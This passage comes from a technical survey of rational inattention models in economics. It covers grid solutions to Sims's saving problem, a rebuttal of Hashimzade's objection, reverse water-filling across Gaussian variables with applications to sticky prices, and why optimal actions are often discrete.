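When the prior is not a mixture of the posteriors, she leaves some levels of spending unused. The posterior then need not integrate to 1 at those levels, and ν can take other shapes. If information is so expensive that she learns nothing, her posterior is her prior, whatever its shape. This contradicts Sims, who thought that the posterior would keep the shape of an F density wherever it was positive. For any prior, and any two levels of spending c₁ and c₂ that she uses, the ratio h(w|c₁)/h(w|c₂) equals exp((U(c₁,w) − U(c₂,w))/λ) at each level of wealth.

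### Solving the problem on a grid

Few payoffs and priors have a closed-form solution, so Sims computed solutions numerically. He reported that it doesn't work to solve for ν(w) from the condition that every posterior integrates to 1, and then for g(c) from the condition that the posteriors average to the prior. Very different functions ν satisfy these integral equations almost equally well, so tiny errors ruin the answer. The equations also assume that the consumer uses every level of spending. The support condition requires only an inequality at the unused levels, and those levels aren't known in advance.

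He therefore maximised the objective directly, on a grid of 16 levels of spending from 0.01 to 0.5 and 31 levels of wealth from 0.02 to 1. The prior probability increased in proportion to wealth. Excluding pairs in which spending exceeded wealth and requiring the probabilities to match the prior left 345 free parameters. His program took about 450 steps and 11 minutes on a 3 GHz Pentium 4.

With log utility and λ = 0.5, the consumer spends exactly 0.4 with probability 0.72 and never chooses several other spending levels. Spending is concentrated at certain levels even though all 31 levels of wealth have positive probability. Sims found this concentration with every prior he tried on the grid, and Jung, Kim and colleagues later studied its causes in *Discrete Actions in Information-Constrained Decision Problems* (2019).

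He also varied her aversion to risk, using the payoff

( c^(1−γ) + (w − c)^(1−γ) )/(1 − γ),

where a higher γ means more aversion and the log case corresponds to γ = 1. He adjusted λ so that the information used was almost the same, 0.88 bits in one case and 0.85 in the other. With γ = 0.5 she spends 0.37 with probability 0.70, and with γ = 2 she spends 0.34 with the same probability. The more risk-averse person puts more of her attention on low levels of wealth, where a mistake could leave her with almost nothing in one of the periods. In exchange, she more often spends modestly when she is in fact rich.

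Sims described some of the posteriors in these solutions as having finite support, which would mean that the consumer had ruled out certain levels of wealth completely, but this can't be exactly right. The exponential formula gives any level of spending that the consumer uses a positive probability at every level of wealth above it, so the apparent zeros within a posterior are very small positive numbers. Some levels of spending can still have a probability of exactly zero at every level of wealth.

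Lewis (2008), in *The Two-Period Rational Inattention Model*, solved the problem on the same size of grid in just under one second, on a similar computer. Lewis also proved that the constraint set is convex, although Sims had called it non-convex. Sims's program, unlike Lewis's, searched over the logarithms of the probabilities to keep them positive, which makes a linear objective and a convex constraint much harder for an optimiser to handle. When Lewis used logarithms too, with a different optimiser closer to Sims's, the calculation took almost seven minutes.

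Lewis also tried a simpler method, the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, which gave the same answer within a minute. Lewis warned that exp(U/λ) can be too large or too small for a computer to store. A remedy is to subtract the largest payoff in each state from all the payoffs in that state, without changing any choice probabilities.

### The cost of assuming normality

Lewis could now solve the full problem quickly, so he measured how much utility the consumer loses under the assumption of normality. He took a normal prior with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.25, and set κ to 1 nat. In one version the consumer could choose any joint distribution of spending and wealth. In the other the distribution had to be normal, so she controlled only the mean and spread of her spending and its correlation with wealth. Her utility was about 4 per cent lower in the second version.

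How much this matters to her depends on her risk aversion, γ. With γ = 2, a 4 per cent loss of utility is equivalent to losing about 4 per cent of her spending in both periods, and with γ = 0.5, about 8 per cent. Under log utility the percentage has no fixed meaning, because it changes with the units used to measure wealth. The 4 per cent figure also comes from a single prior and a single capacity. A joint normal distribution always gives some probability to spending more than she has, so the comparison requires cutting off part of it.

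The unrestricted consumer almost never spends 0.18, although the levels on either side of it are among her most common choices. Under the normality assumption, she has to choose all three about equally often, so her spending responds too smoothly to wealth. Lewis concluded that assuming normality removes some of the stickiness that economists had adopted the theory to explain.

### Hashimzade's objection

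Hashimzade argued in 2018 that the problem was not well posed and that a solution "in general, does not exist". Her claim covered both the quadratic loss with a normal state and the saving problem with log utility. The objection would also affect every result built on the exponential formula, so the exact error in her argument matters.

She begins with the usual objective and capacity limit. Her Lagrangian has a multiplier λ on the limit but none for the requirement that the action probabilities add to 1 in each state. She treats this requirement as a boundary condition, to be imposed afterwards. Setting the derivative to zero then gives

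U(x,y) − λ ln( q(y|x)/g(y) ) = 0, so that q(y|x) = g(y) exp( U(x,y)/λ ).

This is the exponential formula without Z(x). She then uses a result from the calculus of variations. When an objective contains no derivatives of the unknown function, the first-order condition is not a differential equation, so its solution has no free constants with which to fit a boundary condition. The probabilities therefore will not add to 1, except by coincidence.

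The result is correct, but it applies to conditions on the values of a function at the edge of its domain. The requirement that probabilities add to 1 is a condition on an integral, imposed separately for each state. As in the original derivation, these conditions make U(x,y) − λ ln(q(y|x)/g(y)) equal across the actions in use in a state, but not necessarily zero. The common value is the missing multiplier, μ(x) = λ ln Z(x).

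The guessing example shows the effect of leaving it out. With g = 0.7 and exp(1/λ) = 3, Hashimzade's formula gives values of 0.7 × 3 = 2.1 and 0.3 × 1 = 0.3 in state A, which add to 2.4 instead of 1. In state B they add to 1.6. By her reasoning, this problem has no solution. Dividing the values in each state by their sum gives the solution found earlier, with accuracies of 0.875 in state A and 0.5625 in state B.

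In the normal case, the normalising factor found earlier was √(πλ) p(x). With σ² = 1 and κ = 1 bit, λ is 0.5, so

Z(x) = 0.5 exp(−x²/2).

Without the division by Z(x), the total probability would be 0.5 at x = 0 and 0.07 at x = 2. Dividing by Z(x) gives the manager's channel, y = 0.75x + 0.75ε, whose density integrates to 1 for every x.

Hashimzade did find a quadratic payoff for which a normal solution exists, and she considered it a special case with no obvious interpretation. Writing ρ² for 1 − 2^(−2κ) and m for √(κ ln 2), her payoff for a state with mean zero is

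−y² + 2xy/ρ − x² − 2mx/ρ + 2my.

Let z = ρ(y − m), which only shifts and rescales the action. The payoff becomes

−(x − z)²/ρ² + x²(1/ρ² − 1) + m².

The last two terms do not depend on the action, so they can't affect behaviour. The rest is Sims's squared loss with different stakes, and her channel is the same as his when written in terms of z. Her restrictions on the payoff arise because she has to add a function of the state to replace the missing multiplier. They are also why her average action is m when the average state is zero. She used this result to dispute the economist Xavier Gabaix's account of Sims's solution, in which the average action is zero.

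Her argument about log utility makes the same omission. She shows that the integral of g(c) c^α (w − c)^α over spending increases with wealth, so it can't equal 1 at every w, and concludes that no channel exists. But this integral is Z(w). In the example with α = 2 it equals w⁷/(1 + w)⁵, which is 0.03 at w = 1 and 2.14 at w = 3. Dividing by it gives

q(c|w) = 105c⁴(w − c)²(1 + w)⁵ / ( w⁷(1 + c)⁸ ) for c below w,

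which integrates to 1 at every level of wealth. The problem also has a solution under many priors with no closed form, by the existence theorem that Engh proved for compact sets of actions.

Some of her criticisms of Sims are correct: the posterior depends on the prior, full support of the prior is not enough for his F solution, and the F distribution needs rescaling. She also objected that the Lagrangian he wrote for his computations adds a function of wealth to a number. The term with μ(w) should be integrated over w, but doing so gives the first-order condition that Sims used, so the loose notation does not affect his solution.

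The economics catalogue IDEAS lists no work that cites Hashimzade's paper, and Brunel University's repository records it only as a preprint. Neither lists a published reply. The missing step had been available for ten years in an appendix by Lewis. Lewis derived the solution on a grid with a separate multiplier for each level of wealth, then eliminated the multipliers by requiring the probabilities to add up to the prior.

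## Dividing attention among several Gaussian variables, 2003–2022

A manager who sets the prices of several products must divide her attention among them. If her losses are quadratic and her prior is normal, she can solve this problem exactly by extending the one-variable solution. Sims posed the general problem in 2003, and economists have used it mainly to study firms that watch both their own markets and the wider economy.

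### Reverse water-filling

Suppose the best log prices for two products, x₁ and x₂, are independent and normal with variances σ₁² and σ₂². The manager chooses y₁ and y₂, her loss is (x₁ − y₁)² + (x₂ − y₂)², and she can process κ bits in total.

Let D₁ and D₂ be the average posterior variances. The prior entropy of two independent variables is the sum of their entropies, while the posterior entropy of the pair is at most the sum of the two posterior entropies. The one-variable bound therefore gives

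I(x;y) ≥ ½ log₂(σ₁²/D₁) + ½ log₂(σ₂²/D₂).

Two separate normal signals, one about each variable, achieve equality. She then only has to decide how many bits to give each variable.

As with one variable, κᵢ bits leave a posterior variance of σᵢ²·4^(−κᵢ), and one more nat reduces it at a rate of 2Dᵢ. Extra capacity is therefore worth most on the variable about which she is currently most uncertain. She begins with the larger variance and works on it alone until it has fallen to the level of the smaller one. From then on she divides any further capacity equally, which keeps the two variances the same. For any number of variables,

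Dᵢ = min( σᵢ², λ/2 ).

Engineers call this rule reverse water-filling. In a bar chart of the prior variances, λ/2 is the water level, and learning removes the part of each bar above that level.

The table applies the rule to variances of 4 and 1.

| Total bits | Bits on x₁ | Bits on x₂ | D₁ | D₂ | Expected loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
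| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

With one bit or less, she ignores x₂. With two bits, giving one to each variable would leave variances of 1 and 0.25 and a loss of 1.25 instead of 1.

Fulton (2017), in *Mechanics of linear quadratic Gaussian rational inattention tracking problems*, gives a formula for the split. If she attends to r variables, each receives

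κᵢ = κ/r + ½ log₂( σᵢ²/G ),

where G is the geometric mean of their variances. To find r, she starts with all the variables. If the formula gives the one with the smallest variance zero or fewer bits, she drops it and calculates again. For example, take half a bit and variances of 1.5, 1.4 and 0.8. The third variable would receive −0.12 bits, so she drops it and gives the others 0.275 and 0.225.

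If each squared error has its own weight wᵢ, the rule becomes Dᵢ = min(σᵢ², λ/(2wᵢ)), so the agent tolerates less uncertainty about the variables whose errors matter more.

When the variance of one variable changes, a capacity limit and a fixed price of information have different effects on attention to the others. Suppose the manager has two bits and σ₁² rises from 4 to 16. All of her capacity now goes to x₁, and the posterior variance of x₂ rises from 0.5 to its prior value of 1. A manager who instead faces a price of λ = 1 per nat would have made the same choices before the change. After it, she acquires one more bit about x₁, 2.5 in total, and learns as much about x₂ as before.

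### Correlated variables and a general quadratic loss

The variables may also be correlated, and an error in one may matter more or less depending on the error in another. Let V₀ be the prior covariance matrix, V₁ the posterior covariance matrix, and (x − y)′W(x − y) the loss. The expected loss is then the trace of WV₁, which is the sum of that matrix's diagonal entries. Normal signals are optimal for the same reason as with one variable, so the problem is to choose V₁ to minimise

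tr(WV₁) + (λ/2)( ln det V₀ − ln det V₁ ).

The determinant measures the overall size of the uncertainty, and the second term is the cost of reducing it. Setting the derivative to zero gives V₁ = (λ/2)W⁻¹ if W has an inverse.

This solution may not be feasible, because learning cannot raise uncertainty. V₀ − V₁ has to be positive semidefinite, so no weighted sum of the variables can have a higher variance after learning than before. Fulton calls this the no-forgetting constraint. Without it, the manager in the example with variances of 4 and 1 and half a bit of capacity would forget a quarter of a bit about x₂, use three quarters of a bit on x₁ and reduce her loss from 3 to 2.83.

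When the variables are correlated, it is hard to see which parts of V₁ the constraint affects, but a change of coordinates solves this. First, the transformation V₀^(−½)x turns the variables into uncorrelated ones with a variance of 1 each, and the loss matrix becomes V₀^½WV₀^½. This matrix has eigenvalues d₁, d₂ and so on, and U is the matrix of its eigenvectors. The axes are then rotated to line up with the eigenvectors. The rotation leaves the prior variances at 1 and the correlations at zero, and the loss becomes a weighted sum of squared errors with weights dᵢ.

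If N is the posterior covariance matrix in the new coordinates, the objective is, apart from a constant,

Σ dᵢNᵢᵢ − (λ/2) ln det N.

The loss depends only on the diagonal of N. By Hadamard's inequality, the determinant is at most the product of the diagonal entries, with equality when all the other entries are zero. The best N is therefore diagonal, and the problem splits into one small problem for each new variable, with the constraint that its posterior variance is at most 1. The solution is

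nᵢ = min( 1, λ/(2dᵢ) ) and V₁ = V₀^½UNU′V₀^½.

Miao, Wu and Young (2022) prove this matrix form of reverse water-filling in the supplement to *Multivariate Rational Inattention*. They use it as a lemma in their method for problems that repeat over time.

For example, suppose x₁ and x₂ each have variance 1, their correlation is 0.6, and the two errors have equal weights. The eigenvectors point along the sum and the difference of the variables, and the weights dᵢ are 1.6 and 0.4. Their ratio is 4, as in the earlier example, so a manager with one bit uses all of it on the sum. Afterwards each variable has variance 0.4, the correlation is zero, and her loss is 0.8. If she used the bit on x₁ alone, she would also learn a little about x₂, but her loss would be 0.98.

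### Fewer signals than variables

The manager needs one signal for every dᵢ above λ/2, as Miao and colleagues state. When λ is large, she can need far fewer signals than there are variables. She may also need fewer when λ is small, because a combination of variables that doesn't affect her loss has dᵢ = 0.

Fulton illustrates this with an example from Sims, in which someone cares only about the sum of several independent variables. With two variables of variance 1, the sum has a variance of 2, and one bit of information reduces it to 0.5. The best signal is the sum plus noise. It carries no information about the difference between the two variables, so the variance of that difference stays at 2 however much capacity the person has.

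After the signal, each variable has a variance of 0.625 and the correlation between them is −0.6, although they were independent beforehand. If x₁ turned out to be higher than she thought, x₂ would probably be lower than she thought. Separate signals about each variable, with independent noise, cannot produce this correlation. They also waste capacity. Half a bit on each variable leaves the sum with a variance of 1, and she would need two bits in total to reduce it to 0.5.

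Fulton therefore argues that economists should not treat the variables in their model as the natural objects of attention. The decision maker attends separately to the combinations of variables that matter to her. Many different signals would lead to the same behaviour, and the choice among them is a matter of convenience.

### Firms and the price level

The best-known application, *Optimal Sticky Prices Under Rational Inattention* (Maćkowiak and Wiederholt, 2009), uses the way firms divide their attention to explain two facts that are hard to reconcile. Individual prices change often and by large amounts, about 10 per cent on average in American data, but the general price level responds slowly to monetary policy.

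In their model, a firm can change its price at no cost in every period. Its ideal log price is

bM + (1 − b)L + F,

where M is total spending in the economy, L is the price level and F stands for the firm's own costs or demand, all measured as log deviations from normal. If prices rose in proportion to spending, output would not change. When b is small, each firm mainly wants to keep its price close to those of other firms.

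Each firm has κ bits and receives separate signals about aggregate and firm-specific conditions. If shocks do not persist, reverse water-filling gives the split. Suppose the price level moves by a share a of any change in spending. The aggregate part of the ideal price is then wM, with w = b + (1 − b)a. Let R be the standard deviation of F divided by that of M. A firm that attends to both parts changes its price by (w − R·2^(−κ))M on average. Noise in the signals is independent across firms and averages out, so this must equal aM, and therefore

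a = 1 − R/(b·2^κ).

With three bits and equally volatile shocks, R is 1. The price level then absorbs 87.5 per cent of a change in spending if b is 1, meaning that firms do not care about each other's prices, but only 17 per cent if b is 0.15. When other firms give little attention to spending, the price level moves less, so each firm has less reason to attend to spending.

The full model allows shocks to persist. Maćkowiak and Wiederholt fitted the process for spending to quarterly American data from 1959 to 2004. In the fitted process, 95 per cent of a deviation from trend carries over to the next quarter, and new shocks have a standard deviation of 1 per cent. They set b to 0.15. To match an average price change of 9.7 per cent, excluding sales, they had to make firm-specific conditions 11.8 times as volatile as spending. They set κ to three bits per quarter so that firms' prices would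 be close to ideal.

Firms then give 96 per cent of their attention to their own conditions and 4 per cent, or about 0.12 bits, to the economy as a whole. They respond to firm-specific shocks almost as strongly and quickly as they would with perfect information, and the average price change is 9.6 per cent. The price level responds so weakly and slowly to a change in spending that the change affects output for 20 quarters. Feedback between firms accounts for much of this weak, slow response. If all the other firms set ideal prices, a single firm would give about three times as much attention to the economy as a whole.

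These mistakes cost each firm only about 0.2 per cent of its normal output per quarter, so it would gain little from more capacity. But the results depend heavily on capacity, and Maćkowiak and Wiederholt have no independent evidence on it. The effects on output last about eight quarters if capacity is four bits and five quarters if it is five bits. The model also cannot explain why many prices stay exactly the same for months.

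When spending becomes more volatile, firms shift attention towards it, but not enough to prevent larger errors in tracking aggregate conditions. They also track firm-specific conditions less accurately, and output becomes more volatile. In Robert Lucas's influential earlier model, by contrast, very volatile spending has almost no effect on output, because prices then reveal it clearly.

### One signal or two

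These results rely on assuming that the signals are separate. An earlier draft, *Optimal Sticky Prices under Rational Inattention* (2005), gives the example of a manager who reads a financial newspaper to learn about the economy and a marketing report to learn about her customers. But a firm's loss depends only on its ideal price, so this is the same kind of problem as tracking a sum. If the signals don't have to be separate, the best signal is the ideal price plus noise.

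A firm with that signal responds to the aggregate and firm-specific parts of its ideal price in the same proportion, 1 − 4^(−κ). The price level can still respond less to spending than firms' prices respond to firm-specific shocks, because firms want to stay close to each other's prices. Fulton solved the version without persistence and found that the gap between these two responses is at most about 45 percentage points. It is largest when firms make about 75 per cent of the ideal price adjustment to firm-specific shocks. With separate signals, the gap can be nearly 100 points.

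At the calibrated values of three bits and b = 0.15, and with shocks that do not persist, firms respond to 98 per cent of firm-specific shocks whether they receive a single signal or separate signals. The price level takes up 90 per cent of a change in spending when there is a single signal, but does not move when signals are separate, because firms then ignore spending. In the full model, firms pay some attention to spending because its persistence makes it easier to track.

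Maćkowiak and Wiederholt defend the restriction by arguing that people can rarely attend directly to the best decision and must first look at several variables, then combine what they have learned, which is why decisions take time and skill. They also argue that the separation itself is not essential. In a variant of the model, firms can also watch their own sales, which reflect both spending and demand for their particular product. With three bits, firms watch only sales, and prices still respond strongly to firm-specific shocks and weakly to aggregate ones. This happens because sales depend less on aggregate conditions, relative to firm-specific ones, than the ideal price does.

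Fulton replies that the firm itself constructs this combination, its ideal price, as it processes freely available data. He argues that a rule against doing so makes the firm spend capacity on information it never uses. He accepts that real people and firms may face such restrictions, but wants evidence for them in each case.

Mutual information measures how much the firm's price reveals about the two shocks but leaves out the work of combining them, and the disagreement is about how hard that work is. Fulton's version follows from the theory if the work is easy. Maćkowiak and Wiederholt believe it is the hard part of setting a price, in which case mutual information alone understates the cost of a single signal.

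Separate signals can also lead to several equilibria if firms pay a fixed price for information. Suppose b is 0.15 and information costs enough that firms tolerate an error variance equal to 3 per cent of the variance of spending. The price level may then absorb 0, 8 or 74 per cent of a change in spending. Each outcome is self-consistent because firms find spending worth watching only if other firms respond to it. Fulton finds that, for the same reason, extra capacity can leave every firm worse off. Once firms begin to watch spending, the price level moves and they all have more to track.

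### An investor who specialises

The manager spreads her attention because each extra bit about a variable is worth less than the last. *Information Acquisition and Under-Diversification* (Van Nieuwerburgh and Veldkamp, 2010) studies investors, for whom each extra bit can be worth more than the last.

Consider an investor who can buy several risky assets with independent, normally distributed payoffs at given prices. After learning, she chooses her holdings to maximise her expected wealth minus ρ/2 times its variance, where ρ measures her aversion to risk. If an asset has a posterior mean m, a price k and a posterior variance s², she buys (m − k)/(ρs²) units and gains (m − k)²/(2ρs²). Averaged over what she might learn with κᵢ bits about asset i, this gain is

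( (1 + θᵢ²)·4^(κᵢ) − 1 )/(2ρ),

where θᵢ is the asset's expected excess payoff divided by its standard deviation before learning.

The manager's loss contains 4^(−κᵢ), which falls more and more slowly as κᵢ grows, whereas the investor's gain contains 4^(κᵢ), which rises faster and faster. She therefore does best by devoting all her capacity to the asset with the largest θᵢ². With two similar assets and two bits, she gains 2.5 times as much from information by studying one asset as by dividing her attention equally.

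Returns to learning about an asset increase because the investor can adjust how much she buys. Better information makes the asset less risky to her, so she holds more of it, and each further improvement then applies to a larger holding. Two bits of information multiply her average holding of the asset by 16. Her portfolio looks poorly diversified to an observer who ignores what she has learned.

Whether the investor specialises depends on her exact objective. Suppose she instead maximises the expected value of −exp(−ρ × wealth), a standard description of risk aversion. Information then multiplies this value by 2^(−κ), where κ is the total number of bits, so she is indifferent about which assets she studies. The model also assumes that the information is already available and she only has to process it, which Sims doubted for asset markets.

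### Mental budgets

Consumers often set a total budget for a category such as entertainment and think only about how to divide it. Kőszegi and Matějka (2020), in *Choice Simplification*, attribute such mental budgets to limited attention to tastes and prices. Maćkowiak and colleagues describe the same behaviour in a consumer who compares only close substitutes and keeps her total consumption fixed.

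A small example shows how this follows from the matrix solution. Someone chooses quantities y₁ and y₂ of two goods, such as cinema and theatre tickets, and her payoff is

x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ − ½(y₁² + y₂²) − 0.6y₁y₂.

Her tastes x₁ and x₂, net of prices, are independent and normal with mean 4 and variance 1, and she has to pay attention to find out what they currently are. The last term makes the goods substitutes, since more of one reduces the value of the other. If her estimates of the two tastes are wrong by e₁ and e₂, she loses

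(e₁ + e₂)²/6.4 + (e₁ − e₂)²/1.6.

An error about which good she prefers therefore reduces her payoff by four times as much as an equally large error about how much she wants the two together. The weights dᵢ are 1.25 for the difference in tastes and 0.3125 for their sum. If the information cost is between 0.625 and 2.5 per nat, she learns only about the difference. She then always buys five units in total and changes only the mix, so she appears to have a fixed budget for the category, although her payoff doesn't require one.

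If the goods are complements, with +0.6y₁y₂ in place of the last term, the two weights swap. At the same information costs, she learns only how much she wants the goods overall, so she varies the total but always buys equal amounts of each, even when she would prefer more of one.

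## Why the optimal actions are often discrete, 1971–2019

With a normal state and a squared loss, a manager who acquires any information uses every possible price. Under most other priors the manager does not, and the best plan often uses only a few separate actions, even if the state can take any value in an interval and the payoff is smooth. Sims's saving problem was an early sign of this in economics, but he solved it on a grid, so his solution could not show what happens when spending can take any value. Engineers had already proved the relevant result for squared loss in the 1970s.

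### A uniform state

Suppose the state x is equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1, and the loss is (x − y)². A decision maker who learns nothing chooses y = 0, and her expected loss is the prior variance, 1/3. Let C(y) stand for the left-hand side of the support condition, the average of exp(U(x,y)/λ)/Z(x) over states. If she always chooses zero,

C(y) = exp(−y²/λ) · sinh(2y/λ)/(2y/λ).

Comparing power series shows that sinh(z)/z is at most exp(z²/6), so C(y) is at most exp((y²/λ)(2/(3λ) − 1)). When λ is at least 2/3, C(y) never exceeds 1, so always choosing zero is optimal. When λ is below 2/3, C(y) exceeds 1 for small y, so she should learn something. The cut-off is twice the prior variance, as it was for a normal state.

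Below the cut-off, a manager with a normal prior immediately starts to use every price. With a uniform prior, the decision maker goes from one action to two, b and −b, and takes each half the time. Each action must equal the average state when she takes it, which gives

b = ∫₀¹ x tanh(2bx/λ) dx.

| λ, per nat | Actions used | Expected loss | Bits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.667 or more | 0 | 0.333 | 0 |
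| 0.65 | ±0.117 | 0.320 | 0.03 |
| 0.5 | ±0.345 | 0.214 | 0.29 |
| 0.3 | ±0.456 | 0.125 | 0.61 |
| 0.225 | ±0.477 | 0.106 | 0.72 |

At λ = 0.5, C(0) is 0.991 and C(1) is 0.73, so she would lose by adding either action. C(0) reaches 1 when λ is about 0.225, and below that value she starts to use zero as a third action.

### Why the number of actions is finite

The proof uses the fact that exp(−(x − y)²/λ) is analytic in y, meaning it equals its Taylor series around every point. If the state is bounded, C(y) is analytic too.

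Suppose the decision maker used infinitely many actions. She never chooses an action outside the range of the state, because the nearer end of the range would be closer to every possible state. Her actions therefore lie in a bounded interval, so infinitely many of them must accumulate at some point y₀. C equals 1 at each of these actions. If C were not constant near y₀, the first non-zero term after the constant in its Taylor series would dominate close to y₀, and C could not equal 1 at other points arbitrarily close to y₀. So C equals 1 on an interval around y₀ and, because it is analytic, everywhere else too. But C(y) falls to zero as y moves far away from every state, so she must use finitely many actions.

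In 1971 the engineer Joel Smith published an argument of this kind for channel capacity. In his problem the noise has a fixed normal distribution, and the sender chooses how often to use each input between −A and A. The optimality condition again requires an analytic function of the input to take the same value at every input in use. That function grows without bound far outside the limits, so it can't be constant, and the optimal sender therefore uses finitely many inputs. Engineers still don't know the exact number. In *An Improved Lower Bound on Cardinality of Support of the Amplitude-Constrained AWGN Channel*, Wang, Barletta and Dytso (2025) start from the known result that it grows at least in proportion to A.

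Fix proved the result for rate–distortion theory in 1978. He showed, according to *Rate-Constrained Simulation and Source Coding IID Sources* (2010), that the optimal copies of a bounded source take finitely many values when the distortion is squared error. *On Grünbaum's problem for symmetric configurations* (2026) restates his conditions for a source with finitely many values. These conditions are the support condition, including the inequality missing from Shannon's solution.

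The same paper calculates the second derivative of C, which cannot be positive at any action in use because C has a maximum there. With squared loss, the posterior variance after any action is therefore at most λ/2. For a normal state it is exactly λ/2. For the uniform state at λ = 0.5 it is 0.214, compared with a limit of 0.25.

Matějka and Sims (2011), in *Discrete Actions in Information-Constrained Tracking Problems*, brought the argument into economics, apparently independently, since they cite none of these engineers. Their first theorem covers any payoff that depends only on the distance between state and action, provided that

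- exp(U/λ) is positive and analytic everywhere;
- the payoff never rises with distance and is not constant;
- the state is bounded.

The decision maker then uses finitely many actions, all within the range of the state.

### Mixtures of normals

For squared loss, we can say exactly which priors allow a continuous range of actions. C(y) is analytic even when the state is unbounded, because the support condition keeps its integral finite at every y. So if the actions in use crowd around any point, C(y) must equal 1 for every real y:

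∫ ( p(x)/Z(x) ) exp( −(x − y)²/λ ) dx = 1.

This holds when p(x)/Z(x) is the constant 1/√(πλ). No other function works, because the left-hand side is a Laplace transform multiplied by a known factor, and a Laplace transform determines the function it came from. Writing out Z(x) then gives

p(x) = ∫ g(y) · [ exp( −(x − y)²/λ )/√(πλ) ] dy.

The square bracket is a normal density with mean y and variance λ/2. There are therefore only two possibilities:

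- The prior is a mixture of normal densities with variance λ/2, and the optimal g gives the weights of the mixture.
- The prior is not such a mixture, and the actions are isolated, with finitely many in any bounded interval.

A normal prior with variance σ² is a mixture of this kind whenever λ/2 is at most σ², which is why the Gaussian problems had continuous solutions. Few other familiar priors qualify, because a mixture of normals has a smooth density that is positive on the whole real line. This excludes every bounded state, every state that cannot be negative and every density with a corner. For these priors, lowering the information cost λ adds actions but never produces a continuous range.

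Engineers had a version of this result too. Rose (1994), in *A mapping approach to rate-distortion computation and analysis*, reformulated the problem as choosing a function from the interval between 0 and 1 to the possible copies. *Rate-Constrained Simulation and Source Coding IID Sources* summarises the result as showing that the distribution of copies is continuous only if the source meets Shannon's lower bound on the rate exactly, and is otherwise discrete. This bound, used earlier to solve the normal case, is met exactly only when the state equals the action plus an independent normal error. Rose also proposed an algorithm that, unlike Blahut–Arimoto, searches directly for the finite list of values.

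Matějka and Sims test whether a prior qualifies by dividing its Fourier transform by that of the normal error, exp(−λω²/4). The prior qualifies only if the result is the transform of a probability distribution. For a standard Cauchy prior, the division gives exp(λω²/4 − |ω|), which grows without bound, so the prior fails the test and the actions are isolated at every λ. There must be infinitely many of them, because the prior's tails are so fat that any finite set would leave an infinite expected loss.

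Fat tails alone do not cause the gaps. If the payoff is instead −ln(γ + (x − y)²) and λ = 1, exp(U/λ) has the same Cauchy shape as the prior, so the optimal actions form a continuous range as long as γ is below 1. Sims's saver had a continuous solution for a similar reason, since the prior suited her log utility.

The mixture may itself be discrete. In another example from Matějka and Sims, the prior is an equal mixture of two normal densities with variance 1 and means 1 and −1. At λ = 2, the decision maker uses two actions, 1 and −1. At a lower λ, her actions follow an equal mixture of two normal densities centred on those values, each with variance 1 − λ/2. As λ rises above 2, their numerical solutions show two actions moving towards zero. The two actions meet at λ = 4, which is again twice the prior variance.

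### What she gains by using few actions

Matějka, in *Rationally Inattentive Seller*, explains the result through the edges of the prior. If the state is uniform between 0 and 1 and every posterior is uniform on an interval of width 1/2, all the posteriors have the same entropy and variance. A plan with two, three or infinitely many of them therefore uses the same amount of information and has the same loss, so having few actions is not wasteful in itself.

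Matějka sets aside the requirement that posteriors average to the prior. Of these plans, only the one with posteriors on the lower and upper halves meets it, because any posterior in between would make the middle states too likely. Near an edge of the prior's range, posteriors cannot all have the same shape and still average to the prior. A normal prior has no edges, so posteriors of the same shape centred on different prices can average to it.

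He also argues that many possible posteriors must be similar, or they would convey too much information, and that similar posteriors leave large errors. This can't be the whole explanation, because it applies equally to the normal case.

The benefit of using few actions varies widely. When the state is uniform between −1 and 1 and λ = 0.5, the two-action plan raises the decision maker's net payoff by 0.0171 compared with learning nothing. If she had to spread her actions evenly over an interval, the best interval would run from about −0.55 to 0.55, and her gain would be about 18 per cent smaller.

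When the prior is almost normal, a discrete plan gains very little over a continuous one. Matějka and Sims cut off a normal prior at three standard deviations on each side, which removes only 0.27 per cent of the probability. The best plan then uses just three actions at 0.33 nats of information, and five at 0.39 nats. If she instead keeps the continuous plan that was optimal before the cut, C(y) is at most 1/0.9973 = 1.0027, because the cut divides the prior density by 0.9973. By the stopping rule for Blahut–Arimoto, her payoff is then within λ ln 1.0027 = 0.0027λ of the maximum. At about 0.33 nats, that is roughly 2 per cent of what she gains from information. A real person might easily miss such a small improvement, so the prediction of discrete behaviour is much firmer when the prior is far from normal.

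### Kinks, several dimensions and portfolios

The theorem for bounded states also requires the payoff to be smooth at its peak. Suppose the state is uniform between −1 and 1 and the loss is |x − y|, which has a kink at x = y. For λ below 1, the best plan puts probability λ/2 on each of the actions 1 − λ and −(1 − λ), and spreads the rest evenly between them. At λ = 0.2, the decision maker chooses 0.8 and −0.8 with probability 0.1 each. The normalising factor Z(x) equals λ at every state between the two end actions, and C(y) equals 1 throughout that range.

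A payoff outside the theorem can still lead to few actions. The loss |x − y|^1.1 is also not analytic at zero, yet Matějka and Sims computed solutions for it with three actions at 0.59 nats and five at 0.70.

When the state and action have several dimensions, the argument proves less. An analytic function of two variables can equal 1 along a whole curve without being constant, so the proof only rules out sets of actions that fill a region. For example, suppose the state is equally likely to be anywhere on a circle of radius 1, and the loss is the squared distance between the state and the action. If λ is 1 or more, the decision maker always chooses the centre. If λ is below 1, she uses every point on a smaller circle, whose radius is 0.83 at λ = 0.5, so she uses infinitely many actions even though the state is bounded and the payoff is smooth.

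Jung and colleagues apply the theory to an investor's portfolio and to tracking problems. They conclude that discrete actions are very likely where behaviour would vary continuously if information were free.

A simple investment problem shows another way gaps can arise. An investor with log utility puts a share y of her wealth, between 0 and 1, into an asset with return x and keeps the rest in cash. Then exp(U/λ) is (1 + xy)^(1/λ). If λ is below 1, this is strictly convex in y whenever x is not zero, so C(y) is also strictly convex. C(y) can therefore reach its maximum of 1 only at y = 0 or y = 1, so she invests either everything or nothing, whatever the distribution of returns.

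For example, suppose the return is equally likely to be 50 per cent or −40 per cent. Without information she would always invest a quarter of her wealth. At λ = 0.5, she invests everything 38 per cent of the time and nothing otherwise. She would also invest everything or nothing if she knew the return exactly, but a standard forecast with normally distributed noise would often lead her to invest only part of her wealth.

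### Prices that return to the same values

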